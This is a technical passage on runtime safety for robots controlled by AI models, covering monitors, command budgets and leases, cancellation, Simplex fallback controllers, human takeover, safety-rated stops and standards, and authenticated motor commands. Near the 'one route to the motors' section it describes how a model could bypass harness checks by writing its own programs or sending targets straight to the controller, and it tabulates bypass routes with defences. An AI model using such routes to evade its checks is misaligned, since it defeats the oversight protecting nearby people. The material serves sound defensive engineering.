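| What the monitor follows | A sign of trouble for the cup robot | A reasonable first response |
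|---|---|---|
| Motion and progress | The arm lags 3 cm behind its commands, or the hand is no longer getting closer to the cup | Stop and observe again |
| Budget | "Pick up" has used its 20 seconds | Stop, hold position and report |
| Communication | No new command arrives when one is due | Brake locally |
| People | Someone steps up to the table | Slow down or stop under preset rules |
| Familiarity of the input | The camera images look unlike the VLA's training data | Switch to a fallback controller |

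Deviation from the commanded motion is easy to measure because sensors in the joints track their positions. Progress is harder to measure because each tool needs its own metric. For example, the distance to the cup should shrink during an approach, but it stays constant while the fingers close.

ROS 2 can detect some communication failures. An engineer can set a deadline for each stream of messages, and the middleware reports when a message is late or a program has stopped communicating. Lee and colleagues point out that these reports don't trigger a fallback unless someone writes the code for it. That code should run on the robot, close to the controllers, because a remote monitor can't stop the arm if the connection breaks.

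*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* suggests that the event monitor detect people using a small vision-language model that processes video continuously, a set of rule-based detectors, or both.

A VLA outputs an action chunk for any image, even one unlike everything in its training data, so the harness needs to check for unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution score estimates how unusual the current input is. The harness can also cause unfamiliar inputs, as AEGIS did when its corrections pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions. The next motion may still be right when the score is high, so a strict threshold will stop some runs that would have gone well.

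### Budgets and leases in DynaHarness

*DynaHarness* describes a harness that sets limits on each command before the robot starts to carry it out. A small planning model, Qwen3-VL-4B, names a skill and the objects involved. A rule-based supervisor then works out the positions and checks on the command twice a second. It can let the command continue, switch to another skill, start a recovery or ask for a new plan. The skills include hand-written geometric routines, recovery moves and the VLA π0.5, and all of them run under the same execution contract:

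- **Refusal.** The supervisor refuses a command if it cannot work out the parameters or confirm the preconditions, and it records the reason.
- **Budget.** Each command may use a fixed number of control steps, at 20 steps a second. A skill that cannot finish within the steps that remain refuses to start.
- **Lease.** Each command also has a lease, a right to control the robot that expires.
- **Safety check.** A separate check runs 50 times a second. It covers the budget, the lease and a speed limit of 2 radians a second.
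- **Recorded end.** The record states why the command ended: the skill reported completion or failure, the task was complete, the budget ran out or the lease expired.

Some of the test tasks have a step limit of 300, or 15 seconds. Picking up and placing an object takes about 230 steps and turning a knob about 210, so the robot cannot do both and has to choose early. Without the rule on refusals, it would run out of steps partway through the second action. Leases are useful when communication fails, because a command with a lease ends even if the program that sent it has crashed and cannot cancel it.

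In one recorded run, the planning model instructed the robot to push a plate to the front of the stove. The supervisor rejected this at step 10 because the gripper was too narrow for that kind of push, and substituted a pick-and-place. The robot finished at step 245 of 300. From the same starting position, π0.5 alone used all 300 steps and failed.

A monitor that checks once a second can miss a brief success. In a task to turn off a stove, for example, π0.5 turned the knob off and then back on about half a second later. DynaHarness therefore latches the completion signal, so that once a check detects success, the signal stays on until the supervisor reads it and ends the command. In a comparison over 800 episodes, latching raised task success from 69.6% to 73.1%. A latched signal shows only that the goal was met at some moment, so it would be the wrong evidence for a condition that has to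 remain true, such as "the robot is holding the cup".

### What the contract achieved

The main tests used LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark that changes the instructions or moves the objects in familiar manipulation tasks. On 800 new starting states, DynaHarness completed 75.2% of the tasks and π0.5 alone completed 17.5%. A second set of tests compared versions of the system with parts removed. Every version ran on the same 800 starting states, but these were not the new states used in the main tests.

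| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74.0% |
| Same skills, but only fixed retries after a failure | 63.9% |
| Same skills, with the whole plan fixed at the start | 63.8% |
| Without the recovery skills | 73.1% |
| Without seven hand-written contact skills | 16.6% |
| Without the recovery skills or the contact skills | 15.8% |
| π0.5 alone | 16.2% |

Most of the gain came from the hand-written skills. With both groups of skills removed, the robot did no better than π0.5 alone, even though it still had the planning model, the budgets and the leases. Budgets and leases limit what a command can do, and there is no reason to expect them to make a robot more skilful. Responding to failures with new plans, other skills and recoveries added about ten percentage points.

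An early version of the harness did slightly worse than π0.5 alone, at 13.9% against 17.1% on another set of starting states. About half of that loss came from the stove tasks, where the harness failed to detect that the task had succeeded. A monitor that misjudges when a task has ended can therefore make results worse overall.

The tests measured task success but did not count collisions, so they don't show how often the robot succeeded safely. In simulation, the harness got object positions and the completion signal from the simulator, whereas a real robot has to estimate both. On a real arm that used cameras, the harness succeeded in 31 of 40 trials across four tasks, but these results were not compared with the same arm without the harness.

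The records also show that failing runs are hard to rescue. In one round of tests, 254 of 258 recorded failures used at least 99% of their budget. Over a larger set of runs, a failed episode lasted another 173 steps, almost nine seconds, after its last progress. A monitor could detect the lack of progress and stop the run early, which would save time and wear. Choosing a better action is harder. When the researchers returned to such states and tried a different action, it succeeded in 13.0% of cases, compared with 9.4% for carrying on, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later test, releasing the object and retreating succeeded in 7.1% of cases, compared with 19.0% for carrying on.

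The team also trained a neural network on 2.59 million logged decisions to replace the rule-based supervisor. The supervisor had let the command continue in 99.2% of them, so the logs contained little evidence about alternatives. The network copied the rules almost perfectly and completed 593 of 800 tasks, the same number as the rule-based supervisor.

### Cancelling a motion

Stopping a program usually takes one instruction, but an arm has momentum and may be holding something. When the person switches from the red cup to the blue one during a grasp, the harness has to get from one motion to the other without ever letting two commands compete for the arm:

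1. **Request the cancellation.** The harness names the attempt it wants to end and blocks new motion calls. It also marks any plan still being computed as out of date, because the planning model may be working from the old request. DynaHarness attaches counters for the scene and the task to the information its planner reads, and a harness can use such counters to recognise an old plan.
2. **Wait for the skill's answer.** Acceptance means only that the skill has begun to stop. The skill may also have finished before the request arrived, in which case the harness has to treat the red cup as possibly grasped.
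3. **Confirm that motion has stopped.** The evidence should be measured joint and wheel speeds that stay near zero for a set time, such as 0.2 seconds. The harness must also discard the unused part of the current action chunk, which could otherwise move the arm for another half-second.
4. **Confirm a stable holding state.** The arm must be able to stay where it is without dropping, spilling or pressing on anything.
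5. **Observe again.** The robot may have nudged the blue cup, and the red cup may now be in the gripper.
6. **Send the new command.** It goes through the usual admission checks, using the new observations.

If the harness cannot confirm the stop within a short limit, it should trigger a protective stop that does not depend on the skill.

Stopping an arm partway through a task can leave it in an unstable state. If a robot stops while pouring, the tilted jug keeps emptying, so the "pour" tool has to bring the jug upright before it stops. If the fingers have half closed around a cup, opening them is safe only if the arm hasn't lifted the cup off the table. Grid Robotics therefore includes in the capability contract how a skill behaves when cancelled and what state it leaves for the next skill.

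The next skill may be unable to start from the posture in which the arm stopped. A VLA trained on grasps that begin above the table could behave erratically if it starts with the hand wedged between two cups. Grid Robotics describes two remedies, which are to give each skill explicit entry and exit conditions and to allow handovers only from positions the next skill is known to handle. After a cancellation, the harness may need to run a short, simple retreat before starting the new skill.

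Some commercial models can already be interrupted. Grid Robotics reports that a preview version of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 cancels its reasoning and pending tool calls when the user speaks. That covers the model's part of step 1, but the harness still has to bring the arm to rest.

### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

Cancellation relies on the running skill to stop itself properly, so a robot also needs a controller that can take over when the skill is faulty. Control engineers have had a standard design for this since the 1990s, the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let engineers upgrade control software on a running system even if the new module contained errors.

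The design pairs an advanced controller, which does the work and need not be proven safe, with a simpler, trusted controller that can keep the system safe but may do the job slowly or not at all. A decision module watches the system's state and switches from the advanced controller to the trusted one. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining the safety of the trusted controller with the features of the advanced one.

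The switching rule is the difficult part, because the trusted controller cannot recover the system from every state. If the gripper is 1 cm from the bottle and moving towards it at full speed, no controller can stop it in time. The decision module must therefore switch while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep it safe. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues treat finding this region as a key step and calculate it with functions similar to the h of a safety filter.

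For a gripper moving straight at a stationary bottle, with a trusted controller that simply brakes, the rule fits on one line:

```
switch distance = margin + v × T + v² / (2a)
```

Here `v` is the speed, `a` is the braking deceleration and `T` is the longest time that can pass before braking begins. The table uses a margin of 0.05 m, a speed of 0.50 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s². It includes only the time between checks, so delays in sensing and computing would add to each distance.

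| How often the monitor checks | T | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times a second | 0.02 s | 0.12 m |
| Twice a second | 0.5 s | 0.36 m |
| Once per call to GPT-6 Astra | 18.56 s | 9.4 m |

A supervisor that runs twice a second is fast enough to detect a stalled grasp. If it were also the only guard against collisions, it would have to stop the arm whenever the bottle was within 36 cm, which would prevent most work on a small table. A planning model is far too slow to guard against collisions.

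Underestimating the recoverable region makes the system switch when it doesn't need to, while overestimating it removes the guarantee. The region also depends on the robot's condition, since a worn brake or a heavier load lengthens the stopping distance. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) therefore added a second switching rule in a version called RSimplex. A monitor estimates how uncertain the system's behaviour has become, and the decision module can switch because of that estimate as well as because of the position and speed.

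For a robot arm, "stop and hold" works as a trusted controller when the gripper is empty and the arm is in free space, but not in every situation. An arm carrying a full cup has to brake gently and keep the cup level, and if someone's hand is caught between the arm and the table, holding position keeps pressing on the hand. Engineers can verify a braking routine fairly easily, but a routine that sets down any object safely in any scene would itself depend on perception.

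In the traditional design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently after it takes over. A household robot that did this would never finish a task after a brief alarm, so it needs a rule for returning control to the AI model. This rule must be stricter than the one for switching away from the model. Otherwise, a robot near the threshold could alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

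### A proposal to put the fallback in the middleware

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed that the robot's middleware should run this kind of switch, together with two other safeguards. An engineer would declare the limits of each learned model in a file, and the middleware would enforce them. Their sample file is for a model that drives a wheeled base:

| Declaration | Sample limit |
|---|---|
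| Output | Forward speed of 0 to 1.5 m/s and a turning rate of up to 1 radian a second either way |
| Age of a command | 5 ms |
| Computing time | 8 ms per output, 100 times a second |
| Message | 4,096 bytes, delivered within 2 ms |
| Out-of-distribution score | 0.7 |
| Fallback | A named safety controller |

The first safeguard, Projection, checks a command when the model publishes it, to ensure that the resulting motion is stable and that the command will arrive on time. If the command fails the check, the middleware can drop it or repeat the last one that passed. Repeating a command can be dangerous, since the last one that passed may have been to drive forward.

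Isolation reserves processor time and network capacity for the model together. With isolation, the middleware would reject a model at start-up if the robot could not supply both. Today, an engineer sets the two separately, and ROS 2 does not check that they are compatible. There is some evidence that managing such resources helps. Lee and colleagues cite a system for scheduling graphics processors in ROS 2 that cut the delay of safety-critical tasks by up to 91%.

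The transfer of control follows Simplex. When the model exceeds its limits or its inputs become too unfamiliar, the middleware deactivates it and activates the fallback controller. ROS 2 already has active and inactive states for its programs, but an operator or a start-up script has to command the change. The model would regain control only after staying within its limits for some time, which Lee and colleagues do not specify.

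Together, the three safeguards are meant to catch a command that is stable but arrives too late, a problem no single component detects today. Exceeding the time limit would block the command and could trigger the fallback.

This is still a proposal, and Lee and colleagues report no experiments. They don't know how much delay the gate would add to a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second. The middleware would enforce the declared limits, but whoever deploys the model would have to establish that those limits are safe.

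Action chunks would need extra care. Grid Robotics quotes a median computing time of about 47 ms for π0.5, far above the 8 ms in the sample, although one computation produces many commands. If the middleware measures a command's age from publication, the last command in a chunk will seem recent even though it is based on images that are half a second old, so it should measure age from when the images were captured. A separate monitor would also be safer, because the out-of-distribution score in the sample file comes from the model's own program, and a fault there could disable both the model and the warning.

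### A simulated test of runtime monitoring

Qin and colleagues tested a complete governance layer in 1,000 simulated trials. The layer includes a watcher that follows each action and a recovery manager that can retry, return to an earlier safe state or ask for help. Half of the trials contained an unauthorised request, and the other half contained a problem during execution, such as too much force or a person coming close. The layer intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorised actions.

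During execution, the layer detected 61.3% of violations. Unsafe continuation, in which the robot carries on despite a violation, fell from 100% without the layer to 22.2% with it. The robot recovered from 90.7% of the injected failures, compared with 33.4% when the agent controlled it directly.

The detection figure is very weak evidence of how well a real monitor would work. The simulated watcher detected each violation with a probability that the researchers had chosen (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the type of environment), rather than by analysing sensor data. Those four probabilities average 0.60, the measured rate was 0.613, and the paper includes a proof that the two should match. The 100% figure for unsafe continuation also follows from the design, because a system with no watcher cannot stop anything.

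Qin and colleagues discuss this circularity and respond to it by varying the probability from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to 0%. They interpret this as a real trade-off, but the results show only benefits from higher sensitivity, so an engineer relying on them would always choose the maximum. The drawback would be false alarms during execution, which the sweep does not report.

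The results by type of violation are more useful because they show a risk in how the watcher was configured. It detected 75.8% of failed post-conditions but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came close. It was designed to respond to people only in the "human-shared" environment and to ignore them in the other three, including the one for a restricted real robot. A person who walks into an area where nobody is expected may be in more danger than one in a shared kitchen, so a real robot should watch for people in every environment.

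The experiment does show that the parts can work together. For example, recovery fell from 93.0% to 31.1% without the recovery manager in a separate set of runs. The monitor can also fail. If the governance layer crashes, the design halts all actions, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge can cause other failures in time-critical work.

### Handing over to a person

When neither the model nor the fallback controller can finish the job, the harness can request help from a person. Qin and colleagues distinguish five arrangements, in which a person approves actions in advance, approves only the risky ones, can interrupt at any time, can take direct control, or reviews the record afterwards. One robot can use several of these. The cup robot might fetch cups without approval, require approval before it moves a glass bottle, and let anyone in the room interrupt it.

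Their interface shows the operator the current action and its context, the reason for the request and the risk involved. For someone about to take direct control of an arm, that is not quite enough. An operator who takes over the cup robot would also need:

- live camera images, with their delay, and a view of the areas the cameras cannot cover;
- confirmation that the arm has stopped, and what the gripper is holding;
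- what the robot has already tried;
- the controls that are available, and who has control at the moment;
- how long the robot can safely stay as it is.

Whether a robot arm can safely wait depends on what it is holding and who is nearby. It can wait for an hour with an empty cup, for example, but not with a hot pan near a child.

The time needed for a takeover includes noticing the alert, understanding the scene, reaching the controls and making the first correct move. Qin and colleagues did not measure any of this. A program generated their approvals at random, so the finding that the layer blocked every unapproved risky request is evidence that the gate works, but not of how people would perform when using it. They leave a user study to future work.

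Human reflexes give a rough lower limit on how quickly an operator can take over. Grid Robotics cites a finding that people begin to tighten their grip about 74 ms after an object starts to slip in their hand. A remote operator cannot feel the slip and has to see it on a screen, so a full takeover will be much slower, and slower still if the operator is out of the room. If it took five seconds, an assumed figure that may be optimistic, a gripper moving at 0.50 m/s would travel 2.5 metres.

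A harness should therefore never rely on a person to prevent an imminent collision. The fallback controller has to first bring the robot to a state it can hold for as long as the person needs. In Qin and colleagues' example of a robot fetching an object, the watcher detects someone entering the robot's area, pauses the grasp, and then switches to supervised operation.

A handover should follow the same steps as a cancellation. The harness ends the model's lease before it gives one to the operator, so only one of them can move the arm at a time. The operator's controls should start from the arm's measured position, because a joystick or virtual hand set to a different pose could make the arm jump. When the operator hands back control, the cup may have moved and the bottle may be gone, so the harness has to observe the scene again and discard the old plan before the model makes its next call.

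## Stops, limits and command channels that do not depend on the model

Cancellations, leases and fallback controllers work only while their software is running. After a power fault or an operating-system crash, the arm may keep carrying out its last command. A robot that works near people therefore needs protections that work even when both the model and the harness have failed.

These protections are much simpler than the harness, so engineers can show how rarely the protections fail. On the cup robot, they might be an emergency-stop button, limits on the arm's speed and force, and a laser scanner that stops the robot when someone comes too close. None of them can recognise a cup or predict that a bottle will tip, so the robot still needs the other checks.

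### What makes a function safety-rated

A safety function is the whole chain from a sensor or button, through logic, to the part that brakes the motors or cuts their power. To give one a safety rating, an engineer has to show that it runs on hardware the rest of the robot cannot block, that it rarely fails dangerously, and that it puts the robot into a defined safe state.

The safety logic usually runs on a safety controller, a small industrial computer with a short, fixed program. Many safety controllers have two channels that check each other, so a single fault does not disable the safety function. Faults should lead to the safe state; for example, a broken wire in an emergency-stop circuit should have the same effect as pressing the button.

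Two standards grade how reliable a function is. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels, from PL a to PL e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs). KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives the options robot makers now have for meeting the usual grade. One is PL d with hardware that tolerates a single fault, and another is SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour.

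That rate is one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous operation, which would still allow almost four a year across 1,000 robots that never switch off. A dangerous failure means that the function would not work if someone needed it at that moment, but it does not necessarily cause an accident.

Testing alone could hardly demonstrate such a rate, because 95% confidence would require about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the components and the share of faults that self-tests detect. Nobody has comparable figures for a large neural network, whose mistakes depend on what is in the camera image.

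The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required PL d for safety functions in general. The 2025 edition sets a default for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* includes these examples:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
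| Protective stop | Stops the hazards that a protective device, such as a scanner, guards against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when the operator lets go of a switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest default of the four, probably because it is a backup that depends on someone pressing a button. Designers may depart from a default if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard are a separate class, for which PL b is usually enough.

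### What the standards cover

ISO 10218:2025 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the finished application. IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed both as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Authorities now presume that a machine built to these standards meets the requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive that the standards cover. A new regulation replaces the directive in early 2027, so builders should check that the listing carries over. The United States adopted both parts in 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, according to The Robot Report.

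ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 1 that the standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only an application, not a robot, as collaborative. The distinction matters more when a model chooses the task. An arm that is safe near people while it carries a plastic cup may be dangerous once it picks up a knife. The risk assessment has to cover every object the harness permits the arm to handle, which is a good reason to permit only a few.

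ISO 10218 would cover the cup robot's arm in a workshop closed to the public, but not in a home, because the scope statement from ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. ISO 10218 also doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, so it wouldn't cover the wheeled base. ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots. The builder of a household robot can still use the methods of ISO 10218, but cannot claim to conform to it.

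### Stop categories and robots that fall over

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine, which Rockwell Automation's *Stopping Sequences* matches to the categories in the standard IEC 60204-1:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop slows the motors to a standstill and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop slows the motors to a standstill and keeps the power on to hold the position.

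A fixed arm is stable after a category 1 stop. On the Core arm, for example, pressing the emergency stop slows the motors, cuts their power and engages the brakes, according to Standard Bots' *Safety*. The cup robot has a stable wheeled base and could stop in the same way, but it would drop the bottle unless its gripper holds on without power. The 2025 standard also calls for a "normal stop" for routine use, such as at the end of a shift, partly so that people don't use the emergency stop for this. IBF Solutions gives holding on to the load as an example of what makes a normal stop safe.

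A humanoid or four-legged robot stays upright only while its controllers keep adjusting its legs. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Agility Robotics makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, the newest version of which weighs 129 kg. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version that had its safety controller outside the robot and could fall because of a communication fault.

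A safer way to stop a legged robot is to bring it to a halt, lower it to the ground and only then cut the power. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers this option for the four-legged robot Spot as `SETTLE_THEN_CUT`, alongside an immediate `CUT`. The company's *Robot Services* guide recommends `SETTLE_THEN_CUT` where possible, because an abrupt cut makes Spot drop.

Sitting down takes time and distance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to assume that its four-legged robot may need about a metre to stop on flat ground, and more on a slope. A controlled descent also needs a working balance controller, which is far more complex than a circuit that cuts power. The controller therefore becomes part of the safety function and has to meet the required failure rate. If the controller fails, the robot will fall whatever the stop category, and only distance or a barrier can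 protect people.

No published ISO standard covers this hazard for industrial robots, according to the case for a new one by BSI, the British standards body. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, and the draft excludes household robots. ISO lists it as a committee draft. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that it was still under committee review in September 2026 and that 89 member countries would then vote on it. Carole Franklin of A3, the US automation association, gave May 2028 as the target for publication in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*.

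As with a cancellation, the right way to stop depends on when the stop comes during an action. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to stop partway through each action, then withdraw the robot's authorisation at random points and check whether it stops in that way. They should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. For the cup robot, the test should include moments when the cup is half lifted or the bottle is in mid-air.

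### How far away a person has to be

A robot can avoid contact by stopping before a person reaches it. Standards call this speed and separation monitoring. The calculation resembles the one for switching to a fallback controller near a bottle, but the person is moving too. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that ISO has largely merged into the 2025 standard, gives a formula for the protective separation distance. In simplified form, it is:

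```
S = v_h × (T_r + T_s)  +  v_r × T_r  +  d_s  +  C
```

Here `v_h` is the person's speed towards the robot and `v_r` is the robot's speed towards the person. `T_r` is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within range until braking begins. `T_s` is the time the robot then takes to stop, and `d_s` is the distance it covers while stopping. `C` combines the allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

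Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s. The robot stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.075 m, and the allowances add up to 0.3 m. These values are illustrative, and a real team would measure the stopping time and distance with the robot carrying its heaviest load.

| Reaction time | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Stopping distance and allowances | Separation needed |
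|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.05 m | 0.375 m | 1.07 m |
| 1 s | 2.08 m | 0.50 m | 0.375 m | 2.96 m |
| 10 s | 16.48 m | 5.00 m | 0.375 m | 21.9 m |

Each second of reaction time adds 2.1 metres to the distance from a person at which the robot must begin to stop. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per call in the measurements cited earlier, which would make that distance almost 40 metres. A slow model therefore cannot be the component that detects people, even if it recognises them well.

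If the robot slows to 0.25 m/s and stops in half the time, the distance needed with a 0.1-second reaction time falls from 1.07 to 0.74 metres. A robot can therefore slow down when someone enters an outer zone and stop only if they come closer. A balancing robot needs more room. Replacing the 0.075 m with the metre that Rainbow Robotics advises would add over 0.9 metres, and its longer stopping time would add more.

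The cup robot has to come close to a person to hand over the cup, so it needs power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it too gentle to injure anyone. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that pushes a body part aside from contact that traps it, for example a hand between the arm and the table. Part 2 of the standard limits both force, which usually matters for contact with a broad surface such as the arm, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. A cracked glass in the gripper could exceed the pressure limit even when the force is low.

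### One route to the motors

Safety-rated stops and limits are deliberately crude, so the robot relies on the harness's checks for everything else, such as keeping its elbow from hitting a bottle. Those checks are only reliable if every command has to pass through them, a requirement security engineers call "complete mediation".

Qin and colleagues state it as a formal result. Their Proposition 1 holds that every request that reaches the robot's execution system has passed the admission check and has received the verdict "allow" or "modify". The proof is by contradiction:

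1. Suppose a request reached the execution system without meeting both conditions.
2. The system has exactly one channel, which runs from the agent through the admission check and the policy check to execution. The request must have taken it.
3. If admission rejected the request, it went no further.
4. If the policy check returned "deny" or "escalate", the channel did not forward the request.
5. The request therefore could not have reached the execution system, which contradicts the starting point.

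The proof depends almost entirely on its second step, which assumes a single channel. It is useful because a builder can see from it exactly what to establish on the real robot. However, it shows only that each request went through the checks, and the checks' rules could still be wrong.

The team found no exceptions for its own framework in 240,000 decision logs from its simulations. This is weak evidence for a real robot, because the simulation had no other route for commands to take. A log kept by the governance layer would also miss any command that bypassed the layer. A better test would compare the commands the motor drives received with those the harness sent.

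Even in the paper's design, some commands might bypass the checks. One of its modes lets a person control the robot directly, and the proof covers that mode only if the person's commands go through the same checks. A model could also get around a check inside the "pick up" skill by writing a program or sending targets directly to the body controller. Real robots have other routes around checks as well.

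| Second route | How it avoids the checks | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Service ports | A technician's laptop can command a joint directly | Lock the ports in normal use, and have the safety controller shut out the model and limit speed in service mode |
| Unauthenticated middleware | Any program on the network can publish a motion command | Put the motors on a separate network and make their controllers reject commands that the harness has not authenticated |
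| Programs written by the model | The program loads the motor driver and skips the tools | Run the program in a sandbox that can reach only the harness |
| Remote operation | The operator's console connects straight to the controllers | Send the operator's commands through the same gate and limits |
| Software updates | A new version removes a check or opens another route | Accept only signed updates, install them with the motors off, and repeat the tests for bypasses |

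ROS 2 has optional security features that authenticate programs and restrict what each one may publish, but they are off by default. Turning them on does not secure the layers underneath. Lee and colleagues warn that the middleware's policies can fail because of events it does not detect, such as a network interface sending large messages ahead of small ones. The last check should therefore be at the receiving end, in or next to the motor controller.

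Stop signals are an exception to the single route. The scanner, the button and the event monitor should each be able to stop the robot without permission from the harness, but only commands sent through the harness should start motion. After a safety stop, the harness should not be able to restart the robot by itself. ISO's list of safety functions includes an interlock against unintended restarts and "single-point-of-control", which prevents one source from starting motion while another has control.

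An engineer can test the arrangement by switching off the harness, clearing the area and sending a small motion command through every other route to the robot. If the robot moves, the proof does not apply to it.

### Authenticating a motor command

A capability token authorises a call at the top of the system. The motor commands that follow need their own protection, because the controller has to know that each one came from the harness and is still current. A common method works like this:

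1. The harness and the motor controller share a secret key, which the model and its programs cannot read.
2. When a command has passed its checks, the harness adds a sequence number and an expiry time. It then uses the key to compute a short authentication code from the whole message.
3. The controller computes the code again. If the sender lacked the key, or anything in the message has changed, the codes differ and the controller discards the command.
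4. The controller also discards any command with an old sequence number or an expired time, so nobody can record a valid command and replay it later.
5. If no valid command arrives within a set time, the controller starts a suitable stop.

A valid code shows where a command came from, but not that the command is safe. If the harness is faulty or compromised, its commands will still carry valid codes, so the safety controller must enforce its own limits on speed and force. The controller also needs its own update keys, because if it shared them with the harness, one stolen key could remove both layers of protection.

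Industrial safety protocols detect messages that arrive late, twice, damaged or not at all. Many are designed for accidental errors and do not stop deliberate forgery, so a robot may also need protection against forged messages. NVIDIA's sensor links combine device authentication and encryption with a safety protocol for SIL 2.

### How Digit and Spot divide the work

Agility Robotics' Digit has an onboard safety controller that can step in if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. Agility added it after problems with an external controller, along with a control pendant for on-site staff and a category 1 stop that also triggers if communication fails. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller's safety functions meet PL d and that its devices communicate over a safety protocol. Agility still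 did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so its deployed Digits work behind barriers.

Agility's Digit 5 robot, announced in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers by keeping a safe distance from people. AI software and several sensors detect people, and a separate safety controller makes the robot stop or sit down if someone comes too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Early access is due in the first half of 2027, so there is no field record yet. The design puts a neural network inside a safety function, which makes the failure rate much harder to demonstrate. Agility and NVIDIA are contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for such uses of AI.

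Digit 5 uses NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, which has a "safety island", a processor that is physically isolated from the AI processors and has its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes the island as "SIL 3 capable", so engineers can use it in a safety function of up to that level. They still have to show that the whole chain meets the level they need.

In NVIDIA's design for warehouses with cameras on the walls, AI software on the main processors tracks people and vehicles. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. Another program combines reports from several cameras and discards those that arrive too late. A small state machine on the safety island then decides whether to stop a robot or change its speed.

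The state machine can also mute a robot's own safety sensors. In NVIDIA's example, a forklift's sensors register the walls of a trailer as obstacles, so the system mutes them while the forklift is inside and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. If a person enters or the images become unreliable, the system unmutes the sensors. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept, but NVIDIA gives no error rates. While the sensors are muted, people's safety depends on the cameras, and the isolated processor cannot correct them if they miss someone. A system that can mute safety sensors should therefore be at least as reliable as those sensors.

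Spot's software stop requires more work from the developer. One or more programs, usually on other computers, must keep checking in with the robot. If one misses its deadline, Spot cuts motor power. At each check-in, the robot sends a number and the program must return it with every binary digit flipped, so 1011 becomes 0100. A correct reply shows that the program is responding rather than repeating an old message, but it does not prove the program's identity, since any program can flip the digits.

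Since release 3.3 of Spot's software, developers have been able to run the robot without this service. They also choose the deadline, and the documented maximum for the main program is 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours). A builder who relies on such a signal to stop the robot near people has to include the deadline in the reaction time. At the speeds in the example above, a two-second deadline alone would add 4.2 metres to the separation distance.

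## Judging whether an action succeeded

After each action, the harness has to determine from sensor data whether the action succeeded, such as whether the robot picked up a cup, because the planning model's next step depends on the result. A protective stop can keep an arm from hurting someone, but it doesn't check whether the robot completed the action.

### Four questions about one call

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates four questions about every call, and the answer to one is little help in predicting the next. Suppose there are two red cups on the table. The person means the one on the right, but the planning model calls `pick_up(object="cup_2")` for the one on the left. A few seconds later, the answers could be as follows.

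| Question | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harness accept the request? | Yes | The harness's reply to the call |
| Has execution ended? | No, the VLA is still sending small corrections | The skill's status and the measured joint speeds |
| Did the physical effect occur? | Yes, the cup is between the fingers and clear of the table | Cameras, finger positions and the load on the wrist |
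| Is it what the user wanted? | No, it is the wrong cup | The original request and, if necessary, the person |

A harness that assumes a command has finished as soon as it is accepted may send the next one while the arm is still moving. The robot may also drive off with an empty gripper if the harness assumes that a finished movement had the intended effect. In an example from Grid Robotics, a grasping skill reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The arm moved exactly as commanded, but the cup's handle hid the point it was supposed to grasp. The right response is to look from another side and try a different grasp, since the same call would probably miss again.

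The effect also has to last. *RegHarness* (2026), a harness for agents that write robot programs, judges success in its real-robot tests only after the objects have been still for three seconds. Without this wait, a cup about to roll off the table would count as delivered. An object that remains in the gripper counts as a failure.

### Thea's outcome evaluator

Thea's evaluator judges every manipulation, but when it runs depends on the tool. A program ends by itself, so the evaluator runs once afterwards and returns either success or failure. A VLA doesn't signal when it has finished, so the evaluator runs after each segment of the motion and can also return "in progress", which lets the VLA continue. The run also ends if it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

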